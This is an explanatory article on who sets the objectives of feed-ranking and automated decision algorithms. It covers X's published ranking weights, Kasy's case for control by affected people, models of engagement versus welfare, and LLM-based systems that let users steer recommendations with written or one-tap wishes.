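# Giving people control over the objectives of the algorithms that shape their behavior

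## Who sets the objective of an algorithm that shapes behavior?

Many computer systems make choices for people or about them, such as which posts appear in a feed, which answer a chatbot gives, which driver gets the next ride, or which job application reaches a recruiter. Each system is designed to maximize a measurable quantity, called its objective, such as clicks, completed rides or repaid loans. People respond to what a system puts in front of them, so the objective shapes what they read, buy and do. Usually a company or a public agency chooses the objective without asking them. Proposals to change this range from a slider in an app's settings to a citizens' council with binding powers. Most of the measured evidence comes from recommender systems, which select and order posts, videos, songs or news, and a feed is also the easiest case to analyze.

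### How a feed turns predictions into an order

Suppose a person *u* opens a feed. For every candidate post *i* the system computes a ranking score, the number that decides the post's place:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i)$$

Each $f_k$ is a prediction about this viewer and this post, such as the probability that *u* will like *i*, reply to it or report it. Each $w_k$ is a weight that sets how much that action counts, and a negative weight lowers the post's ranking. A model trained on past behavior makes the predictions, and people write the weights into a configuration file as constants. Recorded behavior such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time is called engagement, so the objective of a feed like this is predicted engagement, weighted by how much somebody thinks each kind is worth.

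The social network X, formerly Twitter, published the working weights of its "For You" feed on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that a like counted 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, while a tap on "not interested" counted −43.2 and a report −234. An example with invented probabilities shows how these weights affect ranking. If a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a "not interested", it scores 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.02, or about 0.13. A provocative political post with a 5% chance of a like, 6% of a reply and 0.2% of a "not interested" scores about 0.24 and ranks above the photo. If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 1, the photo scores 0.09 and the political post slightly below zero, so the photo ranks first even though the viewer and the posts are the same.

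The weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take each action, regardless of what other people have already done. A claim that spread after the release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore wrong. Antipov reports that X's developers added a note the next day explaining that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the score at all.

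X also adjusts the weighted sum to get the final score. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of the code, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75 and lowers the score of each further post by the same author. These adjustments are also choices about the objective, even if they look like technical details.

### Who picks the weights

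The platform sets the objective, largely by experiment. In an A/B test, a company splits its users at random into two groups, one that keeps the current weights and one that gets new ones. After some days or weeks, it compares the groups on a metric such as time spent or return visits. Because users were assigned at random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the new weights. The company keeps whichever version did better, then tests the next change. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes A/B testing and machine learning as the standard means by which platforms tune what they show. These tests can establish which weights raise the metric, but someone who works for the platform still has to choose the metric.

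Platforms frequently adjust the weights their algorithms give to users' actions, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted about the code that Twitter released in 2023. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* read that code as counting a reply as much as 27 retweets and a like as half a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes. By August 2026 it was worth ten. The weight on "not interested" then went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by December, according to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a private reader's log of the releases. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, and the weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty for "not interested" fell from about 86 likes to 79.

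Users had no vote on any of this. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X's head of product told TechCrunch the company's engineers would consider code changes from outsiders. X would still decide whether to adopt them.

### Kasy's argument for control by those affected

Maximilian Kasy, an economist at the University of Oxford, regards this arrangement as the central problem of AI in general. *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026) starts from a textbook definition of AI as the construction of systems that maximize a measurable reward. Kasy thinks the main conflict is over who chooses the objective, whereas critics often focus on systems that fail to maximize the right thing, such as a feed that chases short-term clicks at the cost of long-term engagement. For example, an employer might use software to screen out job applicants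 who seem likely to join a union. Better predictions would make that software worse for those applicants, because they disagree with the employer about the objective itself.

Kasy argues that, in practice, whoever controls the inputs to AI chooses its objective. Almost all current AI relies on prediction, which requires data, computing power, expertise and energy. He calls these "the means of prediction", after Marx's means of production. More data and computing power improve predictions, but with diminishing returns, so a company that wants to lead has to buy both on an enormous scale, which few can do. This part of the argument describes who chooses the objective but doesn't establish who should. Kasy states his moral premise more plainly in an interview with the Stone Center (2025), a research center on inequality at the City University of New York, where he says that people should have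 a say over their own fate. With that premise, it follows that the people affected by automated decisions should help set the objective.

Kasy thinks individual rights over data will not give people control over the objectives of these algorithms. He imagines a health insurer that collects medical records under a scheme so private that nobody can tell whether a given patient took part, so each patient can safely contribute. The insurer still learns which publicly visible traits predict a disease, and then turns away everyone who has those traits, including people who never shared their data. The harm comes from the pattern, which no single person's consent controls. His second reason is that people cannot easily leave a network that all their contacts use, so a platform can demand data as a condition of staying.

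An obvious objection is that the proposal says little about institutions. Kasy's brief covers them in a few closing paragraphs, which mention sortition (a randomly selected, representative group deliberates and decides, like a jury) and liquid democracy (people either vote on an issue themselves or hand their vote to someone they trust). He is more concrete in the Stone Center interview. The law would first require anyone who runs an automated decision system to disclose its objective. Co-determination would come next, perhaps through randomly chosen citizens' councils with power to change the objective. Kasy concedes that this second step is "probably the harder one". His precedent is Ireland, where by his account 100 randomly selected people spent a year hearing all sides on questions such as abortion and marriage equality before making recommendations.

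That is a partial answer. X has more or less taken the first step for its feed, but it still sets the weights. For the second step, an assembly that sits for a year is better suited to a constitutional question than to a number that changed four times between August and December. A council could set the metric and some limits and leave the tuning to engineers, but the engineers would then keep a good deal of discretion. Kasy also leaves open who would count as affected by a worldwide feed and who would convene the council.

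In *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, a review of Kasy's book on the subject, Tao (2026) objects that Kasy may understate how hard complex systems are to explain, and that his focus on prediction leaves open questions about generative and agentic AI. The 2026 brief does address chatbots. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further toward answers that human raters approve of. According to Kasy, the owner's values enter mainly in this second stage. It contains a rough counterpart to the weighted sum of a feed, but one much harder to read off a file.

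### Users and affected people

Kasy writes about the people a system affects, while most researchers who study recommender systems write about its users. An affected person is anyone whose options or behavior a system changes, whether or not they use it. The two groups overlap heavily for a feed but hardly at all for hiring software, where the employer is the user and the applicant receives only the result. A benefit claimant whose file gets a fraud score is also affected without being a user. A driver under automated dispatch does use the app, but the dispatch company chose the objective it follows when assigning rides.

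The mathematics of such systems shows how completely the applicant can drop out. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, gives a typical objective for automated yes-or-no decisions as the average of

$$h(X)\cdot(Y - c)$$

where *X* is what the decision-maker knows about a person, *h(X)* is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, *Y* is an outcome such as job performance or loan repayment, and *c* is a threshold. The employer or lender decides what counts as *Y* and how high to set *c*. No term stands for what the job or the loan is worth to the person who applied. Refused applicants also leave no trace from which the system could learn that it was wrong, since a bank observes repayment only from people to whom it lent. Giving users more control over a system like this would mean giving more control to the bank.

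### Five things a person might control

*Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (Harambam, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2019) sorts the controls on a recommender by whether they act on the input, the process that computes the recommendations, or the output. A somewhat finer division separates controls that look alike on screen but leave the platform with very different amounts of power.

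- The data supplied. A person deletes a viewing history or refuses tracking. The predictions change and the weights stay as they were.
- Reactions to single items. A tap on "not interested" gives the model one more example to learn from. How much it matters depends on a weight that the platform sets.
- Settings, such as muted words or a slider for sports news. The platform decides which settings exist.
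- The objective itself. Here a person changes the weights or adds a term to the sum, for example through a wish written in ordinary language, or joins others in participatory design to settle what a system should maximize in the first place.
- The choice of algorithm. A person swaps one ranking method for another.

The last of these is not necessarily the most powerful, though it sounds like it. Harambam and colleagues showed 21 Dutch news readers a mock-up that offered six algorithms, including an "Explorer" for unfamiliar territory and a "Diplomat" for news from the other ideological side. The readers valued being able to influence the algorithm, but one suspected "an illusion of transparency and control" with an advertising business behind it. Choosing an algorithm is only as useful as the options available, and the company that runs the system usually decides what those are. People tend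 to have even less control outside recommender systems. A job applicant, for example, can often decide only what to put in the application.

### What people do, what they say and what they want on reflection

Any control also assumes some definition of preference. Revealed preference is what an observer infers from behavior. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked or when they use a control. Reflective preference is what they want after considering their goals and how the system affects them. One person's three preferences can conflict within a single evening. Someone who has resolved to keep up with local politics might set a slider to "more news" and then watch celebrity gossip for an hour. Stated preferences are not always reflective, since people also move sliders when they are in a bad mood.

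Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users that found a gap between their revealed preferences and their professed values. Researchers surveyed each user's personal values, then compared the posts in the user's feed of followed accounts with those in the "For You" feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with posts that anger them, which the platform treats as a sign that they want more. The result needs careful interpretation, because the survey did not measure what users wanted to read, and some people do want to see what their opponents are saying.

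Long viewing raises the same problem even when the viewer isn't angry. X's August weights always added 0.004 points for each predicted second of viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform that scores viewing this way to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guests love chips or hope someone will take the bowl away.

Their model gives each viewer two selves. The patient self gets an average value *v* from each item and gives up *W*, the worth of whatever else it could be doing. After each item it still wants more with probability *q*. The impulsive self simply reacts: with probability *p* an item appeals to it, and the viewer goes on to the next one without deciding anything. A session therefore has two parts, one that the patient self wants and a tail in which it has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going.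 The expected number of items viewed is

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

and the expected net value to the patient self is

$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression falls below zero, the patient self stays away and both quantities drop to zero. Setting *v* = 2 and *W* = 1 gives these cases:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
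| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Past the limit | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows matter most. The viewer watches nine items in both, so the platform can't tell from session length whether the viewer gained a lot or almost nothing. If the platform can change only *p*, the content that maximizes viewing leaves the viewer with nothing, and going slightly further makes the viewer quit altogether. Someone watching the metric would see steady success until the viewer suddenly left.

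Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing the viewer's welfare when no content is very hard to put down and all of it has roughly equal value. They also find that engagement and welfare can diverge even without impulsive viewing. For example, a long series of instructional videos can hold people for hours when one short video would have been enough. These results are theoretical. The model's parameters are not based on data, and it assumes that tastes do not change with exposure. It also treats the patient self's wishes as the real ones, which is a moral judgment that some people would dispute.

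Still, it complicates Kasy's view that the choice of objective matters more than failures of measurement. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it can observe their behavior and not how much they benefit. A well-meaning outsider would have the same problem. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that re-ranks a feed for the user's benefit must also favor whatever gets the most engagement if it has only the user's activity to go on. Surveys could supply the missing information. For instance, if reported satisfaction rises with session length at first and later falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to put down. But surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than clicks, so whoever sets the objective has to give a small number of answers enough weight against a very large record of behavior.

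## How can a person's stated wishes enter the ranking?

A score built from predicted likes, replies and reports doesn't account for a request such as "show me long history videos, even though I rarely finish them". To include it, somebody has to turn the request into a number for each candidate post and decide how much that number counts. *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing whether people can steer a recommender, lists several older methods, such as adjusting the weights of keywords or tags, changing the recommender's settings, or editing the history it learns from. Most of these require a person to think in the system's categories. Large language models (LLMs) can start from the person's own words, and since 2025 academic groups and companies have connected them to recommenders.

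### A request as one more term in the sum

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add the request to the ranking score as one more signal:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

The sum is the ordinary engagement score for viewer *u* and item *i*. The term *v* estimates how satisfied the viewer would be with the item, given their request *r*. The control weight, $w_{\text{control}}$, sets how much the stated preference counts relative to predicted engagement. At zero the request has no effect, and at a very high value the feed resembles a search result. The request can be a passing wish or a standing rule, such as never recommending war movies.

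The engagement term stays in the ranking because people state only a small part of their preferences. Someone who asks for "something funny" may also hate slapstick and forget to mention it, but their viewing history probably shows that dislike.

The difficult part is *v*, because nobody has rated every film against every possible sentence. Carroll and colleagues use an LLM to simulate these ratings. Given a request and a description of a film, it rates the match from 1 to 5. They average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of using the single digit it would print, so a film can score 3.7.

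Asking an LLM about every item would be far too slow for a platform with millions or billions of them. The researchers therefore use distillation, which means training a cheap model to reproduce the output of an expensive one:

$$v(u,i,r) \approx f(u,r)\cdot g(i)$$

Here *f* turns the viewer and the request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and *g* does the same for the item. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the score. If *f* produced (2, 0, −1), a film with the list (1, 3, 0) would score 2 and a film with (0, 3, 2) would score −2. Real lists are much longer. The platform can compute *g(i)* for its whole catalog in advance, so for each new request it only has to compute one embedding and the scores. For 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, Carroll and colleagues estimate that this is at least 100 million times more efficient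 than asking the LLM about each item.

The distilled score also takes little enough compute to run over the whole catalog, so a request can influence retrieval as well as ranking. In large recommenders, retrieval first picks a limited set of candidates from the full catalog, and ranking then puts them in order. An LLM that scores items one at a time can only re-rank those candidates, so it cannot show a video about history if retrieval found none.

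The requests in the training data came from an LLM, not from people. The researchers started from MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings. One LLM summarized each film, another wrote requests in ten categories (from moods to rules containing "but not"), and a third scored films against the requests, which produced 220,000 examples. The distilled *v* therefore approximates an LLM's guess about what a person means. That may be good enough for films, because LLMs are trained on a lot of text about them. It is less clear whether it would be good enough for a post written ten minutes ago, which Carroll and colleagues did not test.

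### What 19 film fans thought of it

Carroll and colleagues first ran a test with a simulated user instead of human participants. They drew two MovieLens users at random and measured how closely the first user's top ten could be made to resemble the second's. The simulated user tried genre and decade filters, then filters plus up to three rounds of written requests. Filters alone closed much of the gap for pairs with very different tastes. The requests closed roughly another 30% to 45% of what remained. This measure is optimistic because the simulated user could look at the target feed while writing, and a real person seldom has such a clear picture of the feed they would prefer.

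For the second test, the researchers recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with free text added, and the order varied between participants. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the recommendations at 4.4 with the filters alone and 5.4 with free text added. Ease of expressing preferences rose from 3.2 to 6.2, and satisfaction from 4.9 to 5.7. The share of recommended films they had already watched fell from 15% to 5%.

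The large gain in expression is unsurprising, since the alternative was a menu of genres and decades. The result on engagement calls for more caution than is shown in the paper's abstract. Participants marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with free text and 14% without, a difference that is not significant. But a sample of 19 could easily miss a moderate loss, and clicking "Interested" in a paid half-hour session is quite different from spending an evening on a social feed.

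Engagement probably still had a substantial effect on the ranking in this study, even though the request had a control weight of 0.995. Carroll and colleagues found that adding the raw scores worked badly because the two kinds of score are spread out very differently, so they ranked all films twice, by engagement and by fit with the request, and blended the positions. They call this an interpolation, which suggests that engagement gets the remaining 0.005. The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of the numbers it multiplies, and positions in a large catalog can differ by tens of thousands. Suppose that, in a catalog of 87,000 films, one film ranks 1st on the request and 40,000th on engagement. Its blended position is 0.995 × 1 + 0.005 × 40,000, or about 201. Another film that ranks 100th on the request and 1,000th on engagement gets about 105, so it comes out ahead.

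### Shape Your Feed, step by step

Meta has run a related system on live traffic. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe three ways for a person to enter a wish. There are one-tap options on a post, which an LLM writes to fit that post's topic or style, a settings page with topics to select and a text box, and Meta's AI assistant, which takes text or speech. The system then goes through these steps:

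1. An LLM merges the wish into a running text profile of the person's interests and dislikes. It removes duplicates, strengthens topics that recur, deletes entries that a newer wish contradicts, and adds related interests that the person never mentioned.
2. For each new positive interest, the system searches Meta's inventory for matching posts. A lightweight engagement model picks the most promising ones, and some of these join the candidates for the ordinary feed.
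3. A smaller LLM scores every candidate against the profile. A post that fits an interest gets a positive score and one that fits a dislike gets a negative score.
4. The system drops every candidate that scores below a threshold, τ.
5. It ranks the rest by a blend of the two scores:

$$s = \alpha \cdot \text{stated} + (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{engagement}$$

Here α serves as the control weight. But engagement counts twice, because it also determines which matching posts are included in step 2. A person who asks for more cooking gets the cooking posts that the model predicts they will engage with, which could be recipes or kitchen disasters.

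The scoring in step 3 is good but less accurate than the headline figure of 98.85%. Meta's model was right on 95.8% of 1,029 hand-labeled examples. Judging by the published error rates, only about 87 of those examples were matches, so a model that never found any would still have been right more than 91% of the time. Meta's model found about three quarters of the matches, and about a quarter of the posts it marked as matches were not matches.

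Even so, it captured information that the existing ranker missed. Meta already had a model, trained on past taps, that predicted the probability that a person would tap "Show Less" on a post. Xu and colleagues found that the high end of its predictions was almost the same for posts that fitted people's stated wishes (0.208) and posts that did not (0.199), so the predictions barely reflected what people had just asked for.

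### What the live test measured

Meta tested the system for several months on a random sample of adult users in the United States and Canada. The test included only the one-tap options, not the free text and the voice assistant, which give the system most of its appeal in theory. The control group had fixed options such as "spam". With the new system, people dismissed posts 1.70% less often and disliked them 2.74% less often, and a measure of how much they took up new interests rose by 0.16%. These relative changes are small, but all three were statistically significant.

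In an ablation, a test that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes, researchers gave some users the new buttons without the re-ranking or added candidates. These users clicked on the options 3.30% more than the control group, but their dismissals, dislikes and uptake of new interests did not change significantly. Feeds improved only when the system acted on users' answers.

The buttons-only group also makes it less likely that dismissals fell because people had moved their complaints from the dismiss button to the new options. If that were the reason, dismissals should have fallen in this group too, and they didn't. The test measured only behavior, so it can't show whether anyone felt more in control or was glad of the change.

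Besides using the text profile in the final re-ranking, Meta also feeds it back into its main ranking model, where it serves as an input to the predictions and helps choose candidates early on. Xu and colleagues present this as a way to honor explicit wishes sooner, but they don't discuss another possible effect. A model trained to predict engagement will use any input that improves its predictions. If people who ask for less outrage keep clicking on it, the model could learn to treat the request as a sign of interest in outrage.

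Anyone who never uses the controls gets the baseline feed. Xu and colleagues call this the main limitation, because few people stop to give instructions in a fast feed.

### Whoever sets the control weight has the final say

Suppose item A scores 0.9 on predicted engagement and 0.2 on fit with the person's stated wish, while item B scores 0.5 and 0.9. In Meta's formula A gets 0.9 − 0.7α and B gets 0.5 + 0.4α. B moves ahead only when

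$$\alpha > \frac{0.9-0.5}{(0.9-0.5)+(0.9-0.2)} = \frac{0.4}{1.1} \approx 0.36$$

At α = 0.5, B wins by 0.70 to 0.55. At α = 0.3, A wins by 0.69 to 0.62, and B would still lose if it fitted the wish perfectly, so the person can't get B to the top by rewording the request. Under the CTRL-Rec formula, B overtakes A when the control weight passes 0.57. This is the same threshold as α at about 0.36, expressed as the ratio of α to 1 − α (0.36 divided by 0.64).

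The ranking also depends on the LLM's scores and the pruning threshold, τ. If the LLM scored more cautiously, giving A 0.4 for fit and B 0.6, the α needed to rank B above A would rise from 0.36 to 0.67, even though the person's wish and the items were the same. With the original scores and τ at 0.3, the system would remove A before blending, whatever the value of α. A hard threshold therefore gives a stated dislike much more force than a blend does, but it gives the scorer's mistakes the same force.

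Xu and colleagues don't publish values for α or τ. Carroll and colleagues say a platform could easily let users set the control weight themselves. If the company instead tunes it by A/B test, like its other weights, and the metric is engagement, it will honor stated wishes only as far as doing so increases engagement. That limit may be quite high for somebody who wants more of a niche hobby, but it could be close to zero for somebody who has asked for fewer of the videos they can't stop watching.

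### Commands in free text on a shopping site

Alibaba has tested free-text commands with real users on the homepage of a large shopping platform. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands*, built a system in which one LLM classifies each command by whether the person wants or rejects something and whether the condition is strict or loose. A price limit is strict because the system can check it against the product data, while a taste for romantic stories is loose. A filter removes items that break a strict condition. The remaining items gain points for resembling what the person wants and lose points for resembling what they reject.

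The system also has to combine each new command with earlier ones. It keeps the old preferences if the new command expresses satisfaction, adds to them if the new request is compatible, and replaces the conflicting part if the person has changed their mind. In one published exchange, a shopper asks for long skirts, then for light blue, then for a price around 200, and finally rules out floral patterns. The system follows all four conditions.

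During a three-month A/B test, negative feedback fell by 0.71%, the variety of product categories that people clicked on rose by 1.44%, and the value of sales rose by 1.40%. Human reviewers judged that the next recommendations fully met the command in 88.9% of cases. These figures are stronger evidence for free text than Meta's test can provide, but shopping is a favorable setting. A shopper who finds the right skirt is likely to buy it, so the stated wish and the company's objective mostly agree. The result is weak evidence about feeds whose users want to spend less time on them.

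The system also failed the users who had complained the most in the past. Tang and colleagues found that negative feedback from this group rose by 1.6%, while it fell by 2.4% to 3.3% among users with low to moderately high rates of past complaint. The researchers describe the most frequent complainers as chronically dissatisfied and suggest that better recommendations alone won't satisfy them.

The system also had difficulty with changes of mind. In offline tests on data from the shopping site Taobao, where an LLM played the shopper, the strongest version of the system found the target product within five rounds in 41% of cases. When the shopper switched goals in the third round, the figure dropped to 23%. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the system had fewer rounds left to find the new target.

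About 57% of the commands on Alibaba's platform were negative, so a control of this kind depends heavily on how well it carries out rejections. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system for interests written in natural language on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video feed. Instagram already filtered out topics that a user had rejected. When the system also lowered the rank of videos similar to a rejected topic, the topic came back 11.8% less often on the same day and 24.0% less often at 28 days than with the filter alone. The system handled positive wishes fairly well, responding to 79.6% of newly declared interests, and independent judges found 87.2% of a sample of the resulting recommendations to be on topic.

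### Sliders for values

A person may care more about the values a feed expresses than about its topics. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) let people rank their own X feeds by 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and independent thought. An LLM rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user sets a weight for each value with a slider, from −1 to 1, and the system scores a post by multiplying each rating by its weight and adding the results. Suppose a user sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and every other value to 0. A charity appeal rated 5 on caring and 0 on power scores 5, while a politician's boast about helping the poor, rated 3 on caring and 4 on power, scores 1.

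The LLM's ratings were about as good as a person's. On 4,562 posts that several people had labeled, its ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for individual human raters.

This formula has no engagement term, so in Meta's notation α would be 1. Engagement still strongly influences the feed, because the sliders only reorder posts that X's algorithm has already chosen, roughly 210 in the slider experiment. If a person turns up the slider for tradition but X has supplied no posts about it, none will appear in the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that a platform could apply the person's values earlier, to its whole inventory.

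To test whether people could see the control's effect, the researchers showed them two unlabeled versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and asked which was which. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In the first experiment, 141 people compared feeds ranked by a single value that they had rated highly in a questionnaire, and they chose correctly 76.1% of the time. They were right 89.7% of the time when the value was caring, but 47.1% of the time, no better than chance, when it was respect, in the sense of not upsetting other people.

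In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognized their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Assuming that people guessed when they couldn't tell, they really recognized their feed in about 45% of the comparisons with one slider and about 23% of those with several. Beyond that first drop, additional sliders made little difference. The drop is less certain than the averages make it seem, because a test for a steady decline with each extra slider found no significant effect, and the researchers compared one slider with several only after they had seen the data.

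A person who cannot see what a slider does cannot correct a bad setting, and would not notice if a platform ignored it. Still, the choices of people who had all 19 sliders were meaningful, even where their effect was hard to see. Their settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their answers to the values questionnaire, and the resulting order had almost nothing in common with X's. The experiments took place in a single session, and nobody had to use the resulting feed afterwards.

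### A feed built from a written purpose

*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) lets users build a feed from scratch, whereas the systems above all start from a feed that somebody else built. The tool works with Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply feeds. The user describes what the feed is for, and an LLM turns the description into a plan that lists sources (accounts, hashtags, searches, existing feeds) and things to include or limit. The user can edit every part of the plan. The tool collects recent posts from those sources, and an LLM rates each one from 0 to 10 against the user's wishes and removes those rated 0.

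To produce the final order, the tool ranks the posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity, then adds up weighted points for each post's place in each ranking. The user sets the weights, but only by choosing a preset, such as "Focused" or "Trending". Popularity counts everyone's likes, replies and reposts, and the ranking doesn't use a prediction of what this particular user will engage with.

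Fifteen Bluesky users, nearly all of them academics, tried the tool for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Annotators checked posts from a random sample of these feeds against the users' written wishes and found 70% relevant, 16% irrelevant and 7% that the tool should have excluded. Several participants liked being able to react to a post without changing what they would see next, and one said it was a relief not to have to think about that.

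The drawback was the effort required of participants. Four kept refining their feeds and thought the work worthwhile. Five were content with an early version and stopped there. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up or started again with a different idea. One of the happier users still complained that the feed did not learn from behavior: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control".

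Bonsai also takes a lot of computation because it sends every post to a large model. El Malki and colleagues consider this impractical for a big platform and suggest replacing most of those calls with embeddings computed in advance, much as CTRL-Rec does.

### Wishes that are hard to carry out

These methods differ in what they let a person say. One-tap options are limited to what an LLM has guessed about the post on the screen. With value sliders, a person can ask for less boasting but not less football, and can't set conditions, such as wanting caring posts only on political subjects. With free text, a person can specify both topics and conditions. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who wants no political content after 8 p.m., although that works only if the system's information about the viewer includes the time.

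Some wishes are easy to state but don't fit the formulas here, which score each item separately. "Half science, half sport" is a wish about the whole feed, but if science posts score slightly higher, they can take every place at the top. Carroll and colleagues leave such requests to future work. A platform can handle them with a separate rule, as X does for repeated posts by one author, but then someone has to write a rule for each kind of wish.

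Other requests fail because the system lacks the data to fulfill them. One Bonsai user asked for posts by people nearby and for accounts followed by people they already followed. The tool had no location data and could not search the user's network. It still produced a feed, but the feed was full of strangers and the user found it overwhelming. A text box doesn't show what the system can do, as a slider does, so people may think they worded a request badly when the system can't fulfill it.

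People can't or won't write down some of their wishes. One participant tried to describe their own sense of humor and found it "pretty hard to do". Another wanted to see less of a war or political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to put that in writing when other people had to live through it. A third said that writing explicit rules about the news felt bad in a way that drifting into an echo chamber did not. In cases like these, pressing a button on a post is easier than filling an empty text box, because people only have to react to something in front of them. Some participants suggested giving the tool examples of posts they liked or disliked. The tool would then have to infer what the examples had in common.

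## How can a system learn what people want?

Preference elicitation is any procedure for finding out what a person wants, such as identifying what a few liked posts have in common. The methods differ in how much work the person does and how much the system has to infer.

| Method | What the person does | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Scores single items | What the high-scoring items share |
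| Sliders | Sets the importance of a quality, such as novelty | A weight for that quality |
| Pairwise comparisons | Picks the better of two options | The weights that make those picks most likely |
| Labeled examples | Marks items as wanted or unwanted | Where the line between them runs |
| Written rules | Names words or conditions | Nothing, since it applies the rule as written |
| Interview | Answers questions from a language model | A full description of the person's wishes |

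The easiest way to teach a system a preference depends on the preference. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming skills build filters for unwanted YouTube comments in three ways: labeling examples, writing rules, and describing to an LLM what it should remove. Each person first sorted 100 comments by hand, which the researchers used to test the filters, and then had up to 15 minutes per method. Describing what to remove generally produced the best filters fastest, mainly because those filters caught more of the unwanted comments. But participants found labeling easiest when they recognized an unwanted comment on sight and couldn't say what was wrong with it, and writing rules easiest when they wanted to remove comments about a particular topic or event.

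All three kinds of filter were hard to improve after the first attempt. The LLM filter's performance often stopped improving within five minutes, and some people resorted to pasting wrongly sorted comments into their descriptions as examples.

### Comparing two options at a time

People who can't say how much a quality matters to them can often say which of two options is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into weights. It gives each option a score *s* and assumes that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the two scores:

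$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}, \qquad s_i = \sum_j \beta_j x_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature *j* for option *i*, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that the person gives to that feature.

Suppose someone must choose which of two patients gets the only available kidney. This person's weights are 0.1 for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each dependent child and −0.2 for each daily alcoholic drink before diagnosis. Patient A would gain 20 years, has no children and had two drinks a day, which gives a score of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Patient B would gain 10 years, has two children and didn't drink, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Under the formula, the chance of choosing A is 40%. If B had no children, B's score would fall to 1 and the chance of choosing A would rise to 65%.

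The system has only people's choices as data, and it estimates the weights that would have made those choices most likely. The likelihood of a choice depends only on the difference between the two options' scores, so comparisons can't show whether either option is any good. For example, someone may pick the less annoying of two advertisements without wanting to see either.

### Choosing the next question

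Answering questions takes people time, so in active learning the system picks the question whose answer should be most informative. The simplest version, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer the system is least able to predict. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits. A choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely and 0 if the answer is certain. The kidney choice with a 40% chance for A has 0.97 bits, while a pair on which the person would choose the same patient 99 times in 100 has only 0.08, so the system would ask about the first pair.

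Uncertainty sampling can waste questions on matters that are unpredictable and lead nowhere. Suppose a chatbot has to explain treatments for back pain to a new user. Half its users are clinicians and half are patients. Technical terms appeal to 90% of the clinicians and 10% of the patients, and a touch of humor appeals to half of each group. Both questions have an entropy of 1 bit, but the one about humor reveals nothing else about the person. Information gain captures this difference:

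$$\text{gain}(q) = H(z) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H(z \mid \text{answer to } q)\big]$$

*H* stands for entropy and *z* for the kind of user. Before any question, *H(z)* is 1 bit. After either answer about technical terms, the system can be 90% sure of the group, which leaves 0.47 bits, so it gains 0.53 bits from the question. It gains nothing from the humor question. An answer also changes the system's estimates of preferences it didn't ask about. If 80% of clinicians and 20% of patients want references to studies, a "yes" to technical terms raises the estimated chance that this person wants them from 50% to 74%.

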